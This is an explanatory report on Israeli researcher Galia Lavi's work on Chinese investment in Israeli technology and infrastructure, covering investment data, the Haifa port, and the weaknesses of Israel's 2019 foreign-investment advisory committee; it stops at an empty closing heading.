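# Galia Lavi on Chinese investment in Israeli technology and the screening of foreign investment

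## Who is Galia Lavi, and how did she come to write about investment screening?

Galia Lavi is an Israeli researcher who studies China's economic role in Israel and the wider Middle East. She works at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute in Tel Aviv whose papers reflect their authors' own views. Since 2018 she has argued, usually with co-authors, that Israel should decide which assets foreigners may not control, set clear rules, and assign a government body to apply them. She wants those rules to cover advanced technology as well as ports and power stations, but she came to the question through infrastructure, and most of her own evidence is still about that.

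INSS's staff page *Galia Lavi* lists her as a senior researcher, deputy director of the Diane & Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center, and head of a project on the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor, a new trade route. Her other main subjects are Chinese involvement in Israeli infrastructure and the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's program of building transport and trade links abroad. She trained as a historian of China. Her doctorate from Tel Aviv University, "From Foreign Tracks to National Rails", deals with railways in the last decades of the Qing dynasty, which is useful preparation for studying who builds and runs a country's infrastructure. She was a research assistant at INSS in 2015, and by 2021, according to Daily Alert's *Additional Resources*, she was coordinating its Israel-China program.

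### What investment screening is

Investment screening, unlike ordinary financial regulation, is a government's review of a foreign investment for harm to national security, before or after the investor makes it. Lavi's colleague Doron Ella described the Israeli process of the time in a chapter of *Israel-China Relations* (2019), which Lavi edited with Assaf Orion, the retired brigadier general who then directed the Israel-China program. Israeli officials examined a buyer's corporate structure and debt. Unlike several other Western countries, Israel had no special agency to assess what a foreign government might do with the asset.

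Australia had one, which Ella describes. A foreigner who wants to buy at least 20 percent of an Australian company worth more than $252 million has to go through the Foreign Investment Review Board, a panel of economists, industry figures, legal scholars and senior military people that assists the finance minister. The threshold for farmland is $15 million, and foreign state-owned companies face stricter terms. The minister can block a deal for "possible harm to national interests", a phrase the Australians left vague on purpose. The American counterpart, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), advises the president, who makes the final decision.

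A small, open economy has decent reasons not to screen foreign investment. Review takes time, and some investors will go to countries with lighter scrutiny. Dan Catarivas of the Manufacturers Association of Israel, writing in the same collection, described Israel as a small market that depends on globalization and cannot ignore China, and he wondered whether a free economy can set economic objectives for its dealings with one country. Screening also obliges a government to refuse a great power more or less in public. Lavi and Catarivas reported in INSS's *Israel Needs a Clear Policy on Foreign Involvement in National Infrastructure* (2020) that the State Comptroller, Israel's official auditor, found that the government had preferred to have no screening body partly to avoid diplomatic pressure.

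Israel's small size is also the best argument in favor. Australia has more than 70 ports, while Israel had only two on the Mediterranean when Lavi wrote about the comparison, so one contract could give a foreign company a good part of the country's trade.

### From welcome to caution

Lavi, He and Eran (2015) wrote *China and Israel* mainly to explain the Belt and Road Initiative and consider where Israel might fit into it. Jingjie He was an intern at INSS, and Oded Eran, a former ambassador, was the senior researcher of the three. They put Chinese acquisitions in Israel at more than $5 billion over two years but gave no separate figure for high technology. Their examples included the food company Tnuva, the agricultural company Makhteshim Agan and construction work on the new port at Ashdod. The only purchase they listed under high tech was Nextec, which was developing laser and camera measurement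 for the car and aviation industries.

The essay gives more space to the opportunities than to the risks. China had capital and manpower but needed innovation, and Israel could sell it water technology for dry provinces, industrial robotics, remote medical services, and equipment for its plan to bring internet platforms into traditional industries. The essay calls Chinese money for Israeli companies and universities "a welcome phenomenon" at a time when foreign direct investment in Israel was falling.

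Near the end of the paper, the authors raised two concerns. Some Israeli firms led the world in cyber warfare and cyber defense, and the authors thought that even indirect Chinese involvement in them might give China access that would harm Israel. They also feared that know-how might leak through investments in high-tech firms and damage relations with the United States, after Israel had taken care to keep out of military sales to China. They asked for a national assessment of relations with China as a whole, "beyond individual sectors and deals", but did not propose a body to screen investments one deal at a time.

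Vilnai, Orion and Lavi took an even warmer tone two years later in *Israel and China* (2017), written for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's visit to Beijing that March. (Matan Vilnai had been Israel's ambassador to China.) They advised Netanyahu to encourage more Chinese investment in Israeli infrastructure and to improve conditions for cooperation in high tech, though they insisted on protecting the relationship with Washington. They did not mention screening. Their main concern was that too few people in Israeli ministries and universities knew modern China well enough to support growing business ties.

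In November 2018, Lavi and Ella (2018) responded in *Israel-China Ties* to a visit by China's vice president, Wang Qishan, during which Netanyahu said that cooperation with China "has no restriction or limit". They replied that no realistic policy could be based on such a statement. They welcomed Netanyahu's push for a body to examine foreign investments and made two requests. They wanted the government to first list the sectors it regarded as strategic assets and would not open to foreign control. They then wanted the new body to consider everything an investor already held in Israel as well as the proposed deal, because Chinese companies tend to expand beyond their original business and a series of individually harmless purchases can add up to influence.

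Lavi and Ella gave no example of a Chinese investment that had harmed Israel. But since 2017, the United States and China had entered a trade war, Washington had begun examining Chinese purchases of American technology more strictly, and former Israeli security officials had complained in the press about Chinese companies in ports and railways. According to figures Lavi and Ella cited, Chinese investment in Israeli high tech had also more than doubled between 2013 and 2017. They said they still wanted the economic relationship to grow.

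### What Australia was supposed to teach

In her early work, Lavi came closest to making a case for screening technology in a chapter she wrote with Rotem Nusem, an INSS intern. The chapter appeared in the collection with Orion, which INSS published in Hebrew in 2018 and in English in August 2019. Lavi and Nusem treated Australia as a country where Chinese influence had developed further than in Israel. They examined that influence in Australia's economy, politics and universities, and asked in each case whether Israel was similarly exposed.

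Lavi and Nusem's main economic example was the port of Darwin, which the Chinese company Landbridge leased for 99 years in 2015 in a deal worth $506 million. Two years later Landbridge wanted to pledge the port as security for a $400 million loan from a Chinese state bank, and a default could have given a foreign government control of the port. Someone reviewing the lease as an ordinary commercial deal would have had little reason to consider that risk. Lavi and Nusem saw the same kind of risk in Israel, where Chinese companies had already dug the Carmel road tunnels and were building the new port at Ashdod and digging tunnels for the Tel Aviv light rail.

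They conceded that Israel depended on China far less than Australia did. They estimated Chinese investment at under half a percent of Israel's GDP, against 2.7 percent of Australia's. They therefore thought Israel had time to close loopholes and did not urgently need to act. Their wider comparison, which puts all foreign investment at 51 percent of Australian GDP and 3.85 percent of Israeli GDP, is less reliable, because the Australian figure is investment accumulated over many years and the Israeli one looks like a single year's inflow.

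Their recommendations go further than the evidence on investment alone would suggest:

- The government, with economic bodies and security agencies, should decide which strategic assets are open to foreign investors and which must stay in domestic hands.
- Israel should set up "a clear regulatory system" for investments in dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, and in other advanced technologies. Australia's review board could serve as a model.
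- Universities and security officials should work out together how to weigh the risks and benefits of each research partnership, locally and nationally.

Lavi and Nusem justify the second item by arguing that Israel's export-control law was a good start but had fallen behind, because whole fields had developed after legislators wrote it. The point is sensible, but the chapter does not apply it to start-ups. Its Israeli examples of technology transfer come from universities: a $130 million donation to the Technion from the tycoon Li Ka-shing, a $300 million joint venture between Tel Aviv University and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a Chinese drinks company's promise of at least $10 million for a research center with the University of Haifa. Lavi and Nusem refer the reader to Ella's chapter for the design of a screening system.

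### The Haifa Bayport

Much of the Israeli argument about screening goes back to the contract to run a new port terminal in Haifa. Israel's ports were slow, nearly full and too shallow for the largest container ships, so the government decided to build two new terminals, including the one in Haifa. Few companies wanted to run it. Lavi writes in INSS's *Three Years of the Bay Port* (2024) that the American ambassador tried and failed to interest American firms, and that Haifa's mayor eventually asked the mayor of Shanghai, Haifa's sister city, to bring in the Shanghai International Port Group (SIPG), a company under the Shanghai government's control. SIPG was the only bidder, Globes' *Chinese co awarded tender to operate new Haifa port* (2015) reported in March 2015. The two sides signed the contract on May 28. SIPG would run the port for 25 years from 2021 and invest around $2 billion, according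 to Xinhua's *Port project marks new achievement in China-Israel infrastructure co-op* (2015), and Israel's transport minister called this a superpower's "expression of confidence" in the country.

Three years later, at a 2018 conference at the University of Haifa, speakers warned that American warships would stop coming to the port. Others predicted that the Chinese operator would spy on the navy or close the port in an emergency. Haifa is the base of Israel's submarine fleet and a port of call for the US Sixth Fleet, according to the Middle East Institute's *Israel China US Triangle and Haifa Port Project*. Shaul Chorev, a retired Israeli naval officer, made the complaint most relevant to screening. JNS's *Could Chinese involvement in Israeli ports pose a security risk* quotes him as saying that Chinese interests ran against those of other states and that "there is no mechanism" in Israel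 that considers this.

Lavi's view of the Haifa port has softened. In the Australia chapter, she and Nusem wrote that the lease created leverage over the Israeli government. Lavi and Orion (2021), in *The Launch of the Haifa Bayport Terminal*, examined the fears one by one and found most of them overstated. SIPG operates the terminal but does not own it, and Israeli law binds the operator. The state can replace SIPG for breach of contract, though Lavi and Orion admitted that this would be hard with a large company from a global power. They took espionage more seriously. A terminal at the waterline could in principle record the acoustic signatures of submarines, and its Chinese-made cranes carry sensors and communications equipment. They thought the biggest problem was the effect on relations with Washington, and they complained that critics were judging a 2015 decision by later conditions.

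In 2024 Lavi went further and called most of the concerns disproven. An American destroyer had visited within about a month of the port's opening, others followed, and the port kept working through the war in Gaza. The visits disprove the claim that the US Navy would stay away. They are weaker evidence about spying, which would not show up in shipping figures. On that question, she relies on the fact that Israel's security authorities have reported no difficulties.

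So her case for screening rests on timing and does not depend on the port being dangerous. In INSS's *Foreign Involvement in Strategic Infrastructures Requires Clear Guidelines* (2020), Lavi and Shira Efron observed that serious opposition began only several years after the signing, when cancellation would have done great economic and political damage. They concluded that oversight should begin when officials draft a tender. A screening body might not have turned SIPG away in 2015, since there was no other bidder and Washington did not yet treat China as an open rival. But it could have attached conditions and consulted the Americans while changing course was still easy. Ella's Australian cases also support early screening. When Australia blocked two large purchases in 2016, buyer and seller had already signed, and the Chinese response was harsh.

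### How much of this concerns technology firms

Lavi has written little about technology companies, mostly in passages of papers on other subjects and nearly always with a co-author. Her two 2020 papers, with Efron and with Catarivas, are about infrastructure, though she and Efron also fault the new advisory committee for having no authority over technology. Her solo studies of Chinese companies in Israel are about infrastructure too, including Lavi (2022), a study of who won large public tenders, in *China and National Infrastructure in Israel*. She has also written alone about China's diplomacy in the Middle East. Of the papers on her staff page, the closest to the subject of technology transfer is about whether American and Israeli space research could reach China through the United Arab Emirates.

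None of Lavi's listed papers is devoted to investment in artificial intelligence. The subject comes up briefly in the Australia chapter, in a discussion of a research center planned for Haifa. The center was to work on autonomous cars and biometric identification, and a footnote cites a newspaper report that called it an artificial intelligence lab.

Lavi's colleagues wrote most of the institute's technology papers. The INSS list of China studies includes papers by Hiddai Segev on communications networks and one by Orion and Efron on the American-Israeli technology dialogue. The investment data come from *Chinese Investments in Israel* (Ella, 2021) and, more recently, *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (Fadlon and Ben Tzur, 2026). Lavi remarked in the tender study that Washington worried more about technology, but that infrastructure deals are easier to monitor because they are public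 knowledge. A private investment in a start-up may never be announced, so a researcher might stay with ports and railways for practical reasons.

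## How much Israeli technology has Chinese money reached, and why is that seen as a risk?

Chinese investors made about 450 investments in Israeli technology companies and funds between 2002 and 2020. The price of most of those deals never became public. The main count comes from a database that Doron Ella published in February 2021.

Ella used press reports, the start-up funding database Crunchbase and figures from IVC, an Israeli firm that tracks high tech. For each deal he recorded the investor, its ownership type, the target, the year, the sector and, if reported, the price. He counted Hong Kong investors as Chinese. He found 463 deals with a total reported value of $19.4 billion. Of these, 449 were in technology, but eight infrastructure deals accounted for $5.9 billion of the total.

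The technology deals had a reported value of $9.138 billion, but that total covers only the 131 deals for which Ella had a price. The 2016 purchase of the mobile games company Playtika accounts for $4.4 billion of it. Ella assumed that the true figure was much higher, and he is probably right, though some of his amounts may be too high. Start-ups often raise money from several investors at once and announce a single sum, which may include money that was not Chinese. Prices are also missing most often in some of the most sensitive fields. Ella had them for only 18 percent of the deals in chips, compared with 43 percent in communications.

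His count of technology deals by sector was:

| Sector | Deals |
|---|---|
| Life sciences, including medical technology | 122 |
| Software and IT | 108 |
| Internet | 46 |
| Communications | 42 |
| Chips and semiconductors | 39 |
| Israeli venture capital funds | 27 |
| Clean technology | 25 |

These add up to 409, which leaves 40 technology deals without a sector.

State-owned enterprises made only 5 percent of the 463 deals in the database but supplied 53 percent of the reported money, because they bought into large infrastructure projects. Private companies supplied 34 percent. Venture capital funds, which buy small stakes in young companies, put in about $1.5 billion. Ella gave no such split for technology alone, though he found that private companies and venture funds did most of the investing there. State-owned investors also bought some technology, since they made about 23 deals and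 only 14 of the 463 were outside technology.

The number of deals peaked in 2018, but their reported value had been falling since 2016, partly because no later technology purchase came near the size of the Playtika purchase. Using IVC's data, Fadlon and Ben Tzur counted 76 deals at the 2018 peak and only five in 2025, so Ella's database describes a period that has ended.

Other counts differ considerably. A RAND Corporation study that Shira Efron co-wrote found 54 technology investments, worth $5.7 billion, between 2011 and 2018, according to The National Interest's *Israel and the China Connection*. The gap in the number of deals probably reflects how many small investments each researcher found. IVC instead measured the share of funding rounds that included a Chinese investor. Globes' *Chinese take growing slice of Israeli tech investment* (2018) puts that share at 12 percent for roughly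 the first ten months of 2018, up from between 7.5 and 9 percent in the previous three years. Chinese investors also joined six of the 17 rounds of $50 million or more.

### Artificial intelligence

Ella had no separate category for AI, but Anthony Ferrara and Sara Abdulla covered it in a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used Crunchbase data on funding rounds and acquisitions from 2010 to 2021, so their study stops before ChatGPT came out. They counted a firm as an AI company if its main product depended on AI or it made hardware for AI, and found 1,323 such firms in Israel.

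Chinese investors played a small part, appearing in 3.4 percent of transactions, compared with 30 percent for American investors. Deals that included a Chinese investor brought in 4 percent of the disclosed capital, or about $1.38 billion, while those that included an American one brought in 61 percent. Chinese investors never joined more than ten deals in a year, and they joined fewer after 2019 even though they were investing in more AI companies elsewhere. Israel's share of China's AI deals worldwide fell from about a tenth in 2012 to half a percent by 2021.

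These percentages are rough. CSET credits the full value of a funding round to every country with an investor in it, so the $1.38 billion includes money from Americans and Europeans. Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 2017 accounts for much of the American share. The shares of transactions also seem inconsistent with CSET's counts of 476 deals with American investors and 1,031 investments in all, which would make the American share 46 percent. The likeliest explanation is that the total counts a round with investors from three countries three times. If so, Chinese investors took part in about 5 percent of the deals, still a small share.

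Ferrara and Abdulla also listed the ten Israeli AI companies that had raised the most in rounds with Chinese investors. Six of them (Mobileye, Innoviz, Hailo, Cipia, Cortica and Arbe) worked on autonomous vehicles, synthetic vision, robotics or edge computing, which means running AI on a device instead of in a data center. None appeared to be openly marketing to the defense industry. The ranking uses the size of the whole round, so a company could make the list even if Chinese investors supplied only a small part of the money.

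### How a stake could do harm

An investor can learn a company's secrets without controlling it, and sometimes without investing at all. Doron Myersdorf founded StoreDot, a battery company that raised $42 million in 2014, half of it from a Chinese fund. He told Globes that Chinese car companies considering an investment wanted the exact formula of StoreDot's electrolyte. He said a manager has to judge whether such a question comes from a real investor or an industrial spy. He did not say that anyone had stolen anything, but a government that reviewed only completed investments would have acted too late to protect the formula.

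An investor that buys the whole company gets much more. Ella (2019), in *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*, described how Huawei secretly bought Toga Networks, an Israeli developer of communications chips, in 2010. Toga admitted this only six years later, and Huawei said it had wanted to protect its relations with customers in Arab countries. Huawei made Toga its Israeli development center, with more than 200 employees. Other Israeli companies complained that Toga was poaching their senior engineers and that the resulting intellectual property went to China for further development. These companies were competitors and had their own reasons to complain. The secret purchase is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the Israeli public could go years without knowing who owned a chip company.

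Investors may also want influence over what a company does. Oren Rosenzweig of Innoviz, which makes sensors for autonomous vehicles, told Globes about a visit from a Chinese fund that got much of its money from a provincial government. The fund wanted to discuss what Innoviz could do for the province's economy. Innoviz was not willing to change its strategy, but a company short of cash might have been. A Chinese investor can also gain influence by putting money into an Israeli venture fund, which then buys stakes in companies that might not accept Chinese money directly. Ella attributed this claim to others. He also found that Chinese investments in well-known Israeli funds stopped in 2017.

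In their 2020 INSS paper, Lavi and Efron say that building and operating strategic infrastructure creates cyber and security risks for Israel. They also write that international media had reported concern that a large economic presence could give Beijing political leverage, and that Americans feared technology they shared with Israel would leak through Chinese espionage.

They first present the American view of the Communist Party's influence over companies, then largely adopt it. "In the US view," all Chinese companies have links to the government and pursue its strategic interests as well as profit. Later, they refer in their own voice to Beijing's "unique influence" over both state-owned and private companies when discussing electricity and water, where several supposedly separate Chinese firms might together exceed the market share that Israel allows one owner. The claim matters more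 in technology, where most Chinese investors are private.

As evidence, Ella cited official figures that in 2017 more than 70 percent of private companies in China had a Party cell, and most of those had at least one Party member on the board. The Party therefore has a way to influence private investors, but we can't tell from this whether it used that influence to choose a particular Israeli start-up. A venture fund looking for a good return might well have picked the same one.

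If Party influence extends to private firms, state ownership is a poor guide to which deals need review. American experts convened by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, noted that US law gives extra scrutiny to any transaction with a state-owned enterprise. FDD (2020) argues that Israel should do the same. Going by Ella's figures, that rule would have covered most of the infrastructure money but missed most of the technology deals.

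Civilian technology can also have military uses. Ella wrote in INSS's *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel* (2019) that artificial intelligence, cyber security, big data and robotics were in a "gray zone" between civilian and military technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Caught Between Giants* cites Servotronix, an Israeli company that China's Midea Group bought, as an example of how civilian technology can give a country a strategic advantage. Servotronix makes motion-control systems for industries such as chipmaking and industrial robotics.

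The six companies on CSET's list fit this argument. A sensor that helps a car navigate could presumably help a military vehicle navigate too. But CSET did not study whether technology from any of these companies had reached China's military. It also describes AI as "thoroughly" dual-use. If that is right, the label covers nearly every AI company in Israel and does little to help officials decide which investments to stop. They would have to look at what each company makes and what the investor would get to see.

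Lavi and Efron do not take the argument that far. Starting from the American view, they describe the military use of civilian infrastructure as part of Chinese strategy. Their example is a satellite station that a Chinese state company built in Argentina and that US intelligence suspects is used to collect intelligence.

Unlike Australia or Germany, Israel also has to worry about Iran. Ella noted that leaked technology could reach Iran and the groups it supports, which threaten Israel directly. The US Commerce Department had investigated Huawei and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on suspicion of selling American technology to Iran and other countries under sanctions. JNS's *American and Israeli security officials sound the alarm on Chinese investments* reports the same fear among American and Israeli officials, who were especially concerned about Israeli companies working on AI and drones.

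### The American objection

Lavi and Efron warn most directly about the danger to Israel's relations with Washington. They call American opposition to Chinese investment in infrastructure "not without basis" and urge Israel to act before the next crisis. They add that Chinese investment in technology troubles Washington even more, because the United States is competing with China for technological superiority. Their concern about technology therefore rests mostly on the objections of Israel's main ally.

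I think that argument is stronger than it may sound, because a quarrel with Washington would hurt Israel whether or not a Chinese investor ever learned anything useful. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told Israeli leaders that he was concerned because many Israeli technology companies worked with American ones, according to Axios' *Israel forms committee to monitor Chinese investments amid Trump pressure* (2019). The argument's weakness is that Israel would have no standard of its own and would have to follow whenever Washington changed its mind about a technology. Lavi and Efron seem to see this, since they want Israel to define its limits "first and foremost for itself".

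Efron later made the technology argument more directly, writing without Lavi and with three co-authors from outside INSS. In *Aligning U.S.-Israeli Cooperation on Technology Issues and China* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, they wrote that Chinese investment in Israeli technology companies "remains largely unregulated" and that Israel had not fully adapted to the blurring line between civilian and dual-use products.

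### The case for leaving start-ups alone

Critics of screening can point out that China supplies little of Israel's foreign capital. Ella put its share at under 10 percent, and Fadlon and Ben Tzur give 6.7 percent for 2020. For high tech in 2018, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China-Israel Technology Triangle* puts the Chinese share at 3 percent and the American share at 35 percent, while IVC estimated that Chinese investors provided 7 percent of start-up funding that year. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon, found Chinese investors in 10 to 16 percent of US venture deals between 2015 and 2017, a somewhat higher share than IVC found in Israel over the same years.

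These figures are good evidence that China could not coerce Israeli high tech by threatening to withdraw its money, but they do little to address the fear of leaks. Ella himself said the criticism was less about the amount invested than about which technologies Chinese investors were buying into. Playtika, which makes mobile games, was by far the largest technology deal in his database, but a stake worth a hundredth as much in a chip designer could be more of a problem.

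Israel's finance minister, Moshe Kahlon, had a different objection. He told Mnuchin in 2019 that regulating the technology industry could drive start-ups out of the country and badly damage the economy, Axios reported. According to Ella, the Finance Ministry and other economic bodies also feared that rigid oversight would scare off investors and might cause a brain drain. The government left technology out of the new advisory committee's remit.

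Kahlon had reason to be careful. The Israel Innovation Authority's *47% of R&D in Israel in 2023 Was Funded by Foreign Investors* shows how heavily Israeli technology depends on foreign money. The industry had also objected strongly to an earlier plan for supervision. In January 2016 a committee led by the Defense Ministry's export-control agency drafted a plan for special supervision of purchases of Israeli cyber companies. The draft infuriated the companies, according to Ella. Netanyahu appointed another committee to study the matter, and then dropped the plan.

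That episode is evidence of the industry's political strength, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies would have left, because the rule never took effect. It also isn't obvious where a start-up would go to avoid a review of its Chinese investors. The natural destination is the United States, where CFIUS takes a harder line on China than Israel does.

The two objections are also in tension. If China provides only a few percent of the capital, Israel could turn away some Chinese investors without leaving its start-ups short of money. The serious economic danger is that a clumsy system would also delay American and European investors, who provide most of the money. A government can reduce that danger by naming the technologies it cares about and deciding quickly. In his 2019 INSS paper, Ella asked for a clear definition of the sectors that needed review and suggested a lower threshold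 for investors that foreign governments control.

CNAS proposed that American investors replace Chinese ones, but the Americans could replace only the money, not all the help that came with it. Innoviz's Chinese investor lent the company its offices for job interviews in Shanghai and helped it work out which of China's more than 100 car companies were worth talking to. An American fund would have had a harder time doing that.

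## How does the 2019 advisory committee work, and what did Lavi and her co-authors find lacking?

The advisory committee can warn a government regulator about a foreign investment, but only if the regulator asks, and the regulator may ignore the warning and approve the deal. Lavi and her co-authors thought this left too much of the decision to officials whose main job is to get ports and power stations built.

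### The rules as the cabinet wrote them

The security cabinet created the committee on October 30, 2019, in resolution B/372, and regulators could send it cases from January 1, 2020. The resolution, which CSET translated as the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2019), places the committee in the Finance Ministry, with the ministry's chief economist as chair. Senior officials from the Defense Ministry and the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, are also members.

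The translation lists the Foreign Ministry as a member in one section and an observer in another. The ministry was almost certainly an observer at first. *Israeli Cabinet Greenlights Advisory Body for Foreign Investments* (Filut, 2019) reported that the prime minister's office announced it as one, and *Scoop* (Axios, 2022) reported that the cabinet promoted it from observer to full member in 2022.

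The committee can consider a transaction only if the foreign investor already needs a permit or license from a regulator on the cabinet's list. The list covers the Bank of Israel, the authorities for securities and insurance, and the officials responsible for finance, transport, communications and energy, including water, electricity and gas. Technology fell outside the committee's remit without an explicit ban, because Israel had no regulator that approved investments in start-ups.

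A regulator who thinks a deal might harm national security may send the committee a query. The members then consider whether the investor could gain substantial influence over the asset, or learn something, in a way that might harm Israel's security or foreign relations. They must also consider economic factors. Meanwhile, the National Security Council collects the views of the Shin Bet (the internal security service), the Mossad, the cyber directorate and the two ministries concerned. The committee has 30 days to answer, and these consultations do not extend the deadline.

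All the members must agree on the committee's answer. If one member refuses to join an objection, the committee sends no opinion, and once the 30 days have passed, the regulator is to assume that the committee sees no reason to stop the deal. A single member can therefore block an objection. For example, the Defense Ministry could not stop a purchase if the chief economist refused to object. Axios reported in 2019 that each member had a veto over deals with China, but the resolution does not give them that power.

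The regulator makes the final decision, even when all the committee's members object, and it can approve the investment without waiting for their opinion. In exceptional cases the committee may ask a regulator to refer a deal, but the regulator may refuse.

The cabinet also told the security agencies to send regulators their views on an investment only through the committee, unless the prime minister decides otherwise in a particular case or another law allows it. For example, if a transport official chose not to refer a port contract, the Shin Bet normally could not write to that official with its concerns.

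### The Sorek 2 tender

Lavi and Efron wrote their June 2020 paper just after Israel had chosen IDE Technologies, an Israeli company, to build the Sorek 2 desalination plant and run it for 25 years. The other finalist was Hutchison Water, part of the group controlled by Li Ka-shing, the Hong Kong tycoon who had donated to the Technion. According to Haaretz's *Amid U.S. Pressure, Chinese Firm Loses Tender for Israeli Plant*, the site is near the Soreq Nuclear Research Center and an air base that hosts American-Israeli missile tests.

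US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited Israel that May and warned against Chinese involvement in infrastructure. He reportedly asked the government not to choose Hutchison (Globes, *IDE wins Sorek 2 desalination tender amid US pressure*). The government chose IDE on May 26.

Officials said IDE won on price. It offered water at 1.45 shekels per cubic meter, 0.65 shekels below the lowest price Israel was then paying. Reuters' *Israel taps local desalination firm IDE over Hong Kong rival* (2020) quoted the energy minister, Yuval Steinitz, as saying IDE's bid was cheaper than the others "by a significant margin". A bid that low could well have won without Pompeo's involvement. But it also meant the government didn't have to decide what to do if the Chinese-linked company had been cheapest.

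For that reason, Lavi and Efron called the result a reprieve. In their INSS paper they listed upcoming tenders, including two light rail lines in Tel Aviv, another between Haifa and Nazareth, the sale of the Ashdod desalination plant, and upgrades to two ports. All fell within the committee's remit, but Lavi and Efron could not tell whether regulators would consult the committee or follow its advice.

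### Six weaknesses

Lavi and Efron listed the committee's limitations in one long sentence and did not explain what each would let through. Readers can work out most of this from the resolution.

Lavi and her co-authors first objected that the committee had no basis in legislation. A cabinet resolution can instruct ministries, but it cannot give a regulator new legal powers over an investor. The cabinet acknowledged this in the resolution, which lets a regulator weigh national security only if the law already does. A regulator whose governing law deals only with competition and financial soundness would have no legal ground to reject an investor, even if the committee unanimously warned against the deal. The cabinet gave officials 120 days to determine whether the laws needed changing.

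Because referral is voluntary, a deal can go through if the regulator misses the risk, or sees it but wants the project anyway. Regulators can also agree with the committee on a list of subjects for referral. Once they do, they may refer other subjects only for special reasons, so an out-of-date list could prevent the committee from reviewing a new kind of risk.

The committee's advice is also non-binding, so a regulator can approve a deal that every member considers dangerous. This probably matters less than the fact that referral is voluntary, because an official would find it harder to overrule the Defense Ministry and the National Security Council in writing than to leave a deal unreferred.

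Lavi and Efron also pointed out that the committee's staff had other duties. Checking a Chinese buyer can mean tracing its owners through several layers of companies, and the committee has a month to do it. If the staff run out of time, the regulator has to treat the committee's silence as approval.

Lavi and her co-authors also criticized the committee for not discussing investments that fell short of control, or indirect ones made through venture capital funds. The point about control is slightly too broad, though it is stronger outside finance. According to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande's guide *Foreign Direct Investments in Israel*, anyone who wants to hold more than 5 percent of an Israeli bank or insurer needs a permit, so a regulator could refer a fairly small stake in one to the committee.

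Lavi and Efron were also right about the funds. The resolution treats a fund as foreign only if Israelis do not control it, so an Israeli-controlled fund counts as Israeli even if much of its money comes from China.

Lavi and her co-authors mainly criticize the committee's lack of authority over technology. The Communications Ministry oversees licensed telephone companies, but a company that designs chips for telephone networks may not need a license. Huawei's secret purchase of Toga Networks would presumably have been outside the committee's authority.

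### An invented example

Imagine that a Chinese-controlled venture fund in Shenzhen buys 8 percent of an Israeli start-up. The start-up makes computer-vision software for warehouse robots, and the same software could help a drone recognize vehicles. The fund gets a seat on the board and regular technical reports. (The fund, the company and the deal are all invented.)

The fund is a foreign entity under the 2019 rules, but the start-up has no license from any regulator on the list, and nobody has to approve the sale of its shares. The purchase is therefore not a "foreign investment" as the cabinet defined the term, and no official has to be told about it. The committee cannot ask for a referral either, because there is no regulator to ask. The fund would have needed a permit to buy 8 percent of an insurance company.

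The government could require a ministry to approve foreign investments in computer vision without changing anything else. If the requirement applied only to purchases of control, an 8 percent stake would be too small to trigger it. If it covered smaller stakes, an official who was thinking about warehouses might see no reason to refer the deal to the committee. If the official did refer it, one committee member could block an objection, and even if all the members objected, the ministry could still approve the purchase. The fund could also avoid the process by putting its money into an Israeli-controlled venture fund, which would then buy the shares.

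### What the State Comptroller found

The State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, published his report on August 3, 2020. His staff did the audit between December 2018 and June 2019, before the committee existed, and he later added an assessment of the cabinet's design for the committee. He called the resolution a positive step but made two of the same criticisms as Lavi and her co-authors. The report's English abstract, *Foreign Companies’ Involvement in the Construction and Operation of Vital National Infrastructure* (2021), criticizes the lack of any duty to consult the committee and warns that late consultation could cause "irreversible damage".

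The audit also covers an international tender to operate vital infrastructure that the published version does not name. The dates fit the new port in Haifa. The National Security Council had prepared the security guidelines in 2013 and 2014 with the army and the Shin Bet but without the Defense Ministry. The conditions for bidders restricted companies owned by the Israeli government but not companies owned by foreign governments. A bidder's home country needed only to have diplomatic and full trade relations with Israel. The State Comptroller noted that this condition has nothing to do with national security.

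Englman was concerned that security officials might object only after a foreign company had won a tender. The state might then have to compensate the company, and officials might let a risky contract stand to avoid that expense or a diplomatic quarrel. In February 2019 the National Economic Council, which advises the prime minister, had proposed that officials report to the committee before opening a tender, but the resolution did not include the proposal.

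Security officials had also wanted a stronger committee. The Defense Ministry's security directorate told the auditors that voluntary consultation weakened the mechanism. The Shin Bet said it had consistently asked for mandatory consultation with security agencies in defined cases, and its deputy head had made this request to the cabinet in July 2019.

### Why the government chose a weak committee

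The National Security Council recommended legislation for a screening body in September 2016, with support from the Justice Ministry, the Defense Ministry and the Shin Bet. The National Economic Council and senior officials in the Finance and Economy ministries opposed a central body. Milman (2019) reported in *Israel's National Security Council Pushing for Local Committee on Foreign Investments* that by March 2019 the National Security Council was preparing to propose a committee that it would lead, with a majority of members from security agencies.

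Kahlon, the finance minister, won the argument in October. His ministry had some reason to fear losing investors. Filut reported that foreign direct investment had fallen by 43 percent between the second half of 2018 and the first half of 2019. Opponents also feared that foreign investors in technology companies would have to answer to a secretive security body that did not have to explain itself to them.

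The Prime Minister's Office gave the auditors three reasons for not requiring regulators to consult the committee. It wanted to protect the regulators' independence, it thought investors might see a stricter system as a barrier, and it feared that a national approval body would attract diplomatic pressure over particular deals.

The argument about independence is weak because an official who has to ask for advice can still reject it, as the State Comptroller of Israel pointed out. Sorek 2 counts against the argument about diplomatic pressure, since Pompeo intervened even though Israel had no body with the power to approve or reject the bid. The government may also have been thinking of China, which could have protested a formal refusal more easily than the loss of a tender on price. The concern about investors is the most serious of the three, but it applies more to a slow or unpredictable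 review than to a duty to ask for an opinion within 30 days.

The economic officials had earlier been more open to regulating investment in technology. In October 2016, the National Economic Council opposed a central body but wrote that there was room to consider regulating foreign investment in technologies with security implications.

### What Lavi and Catarivas proposed

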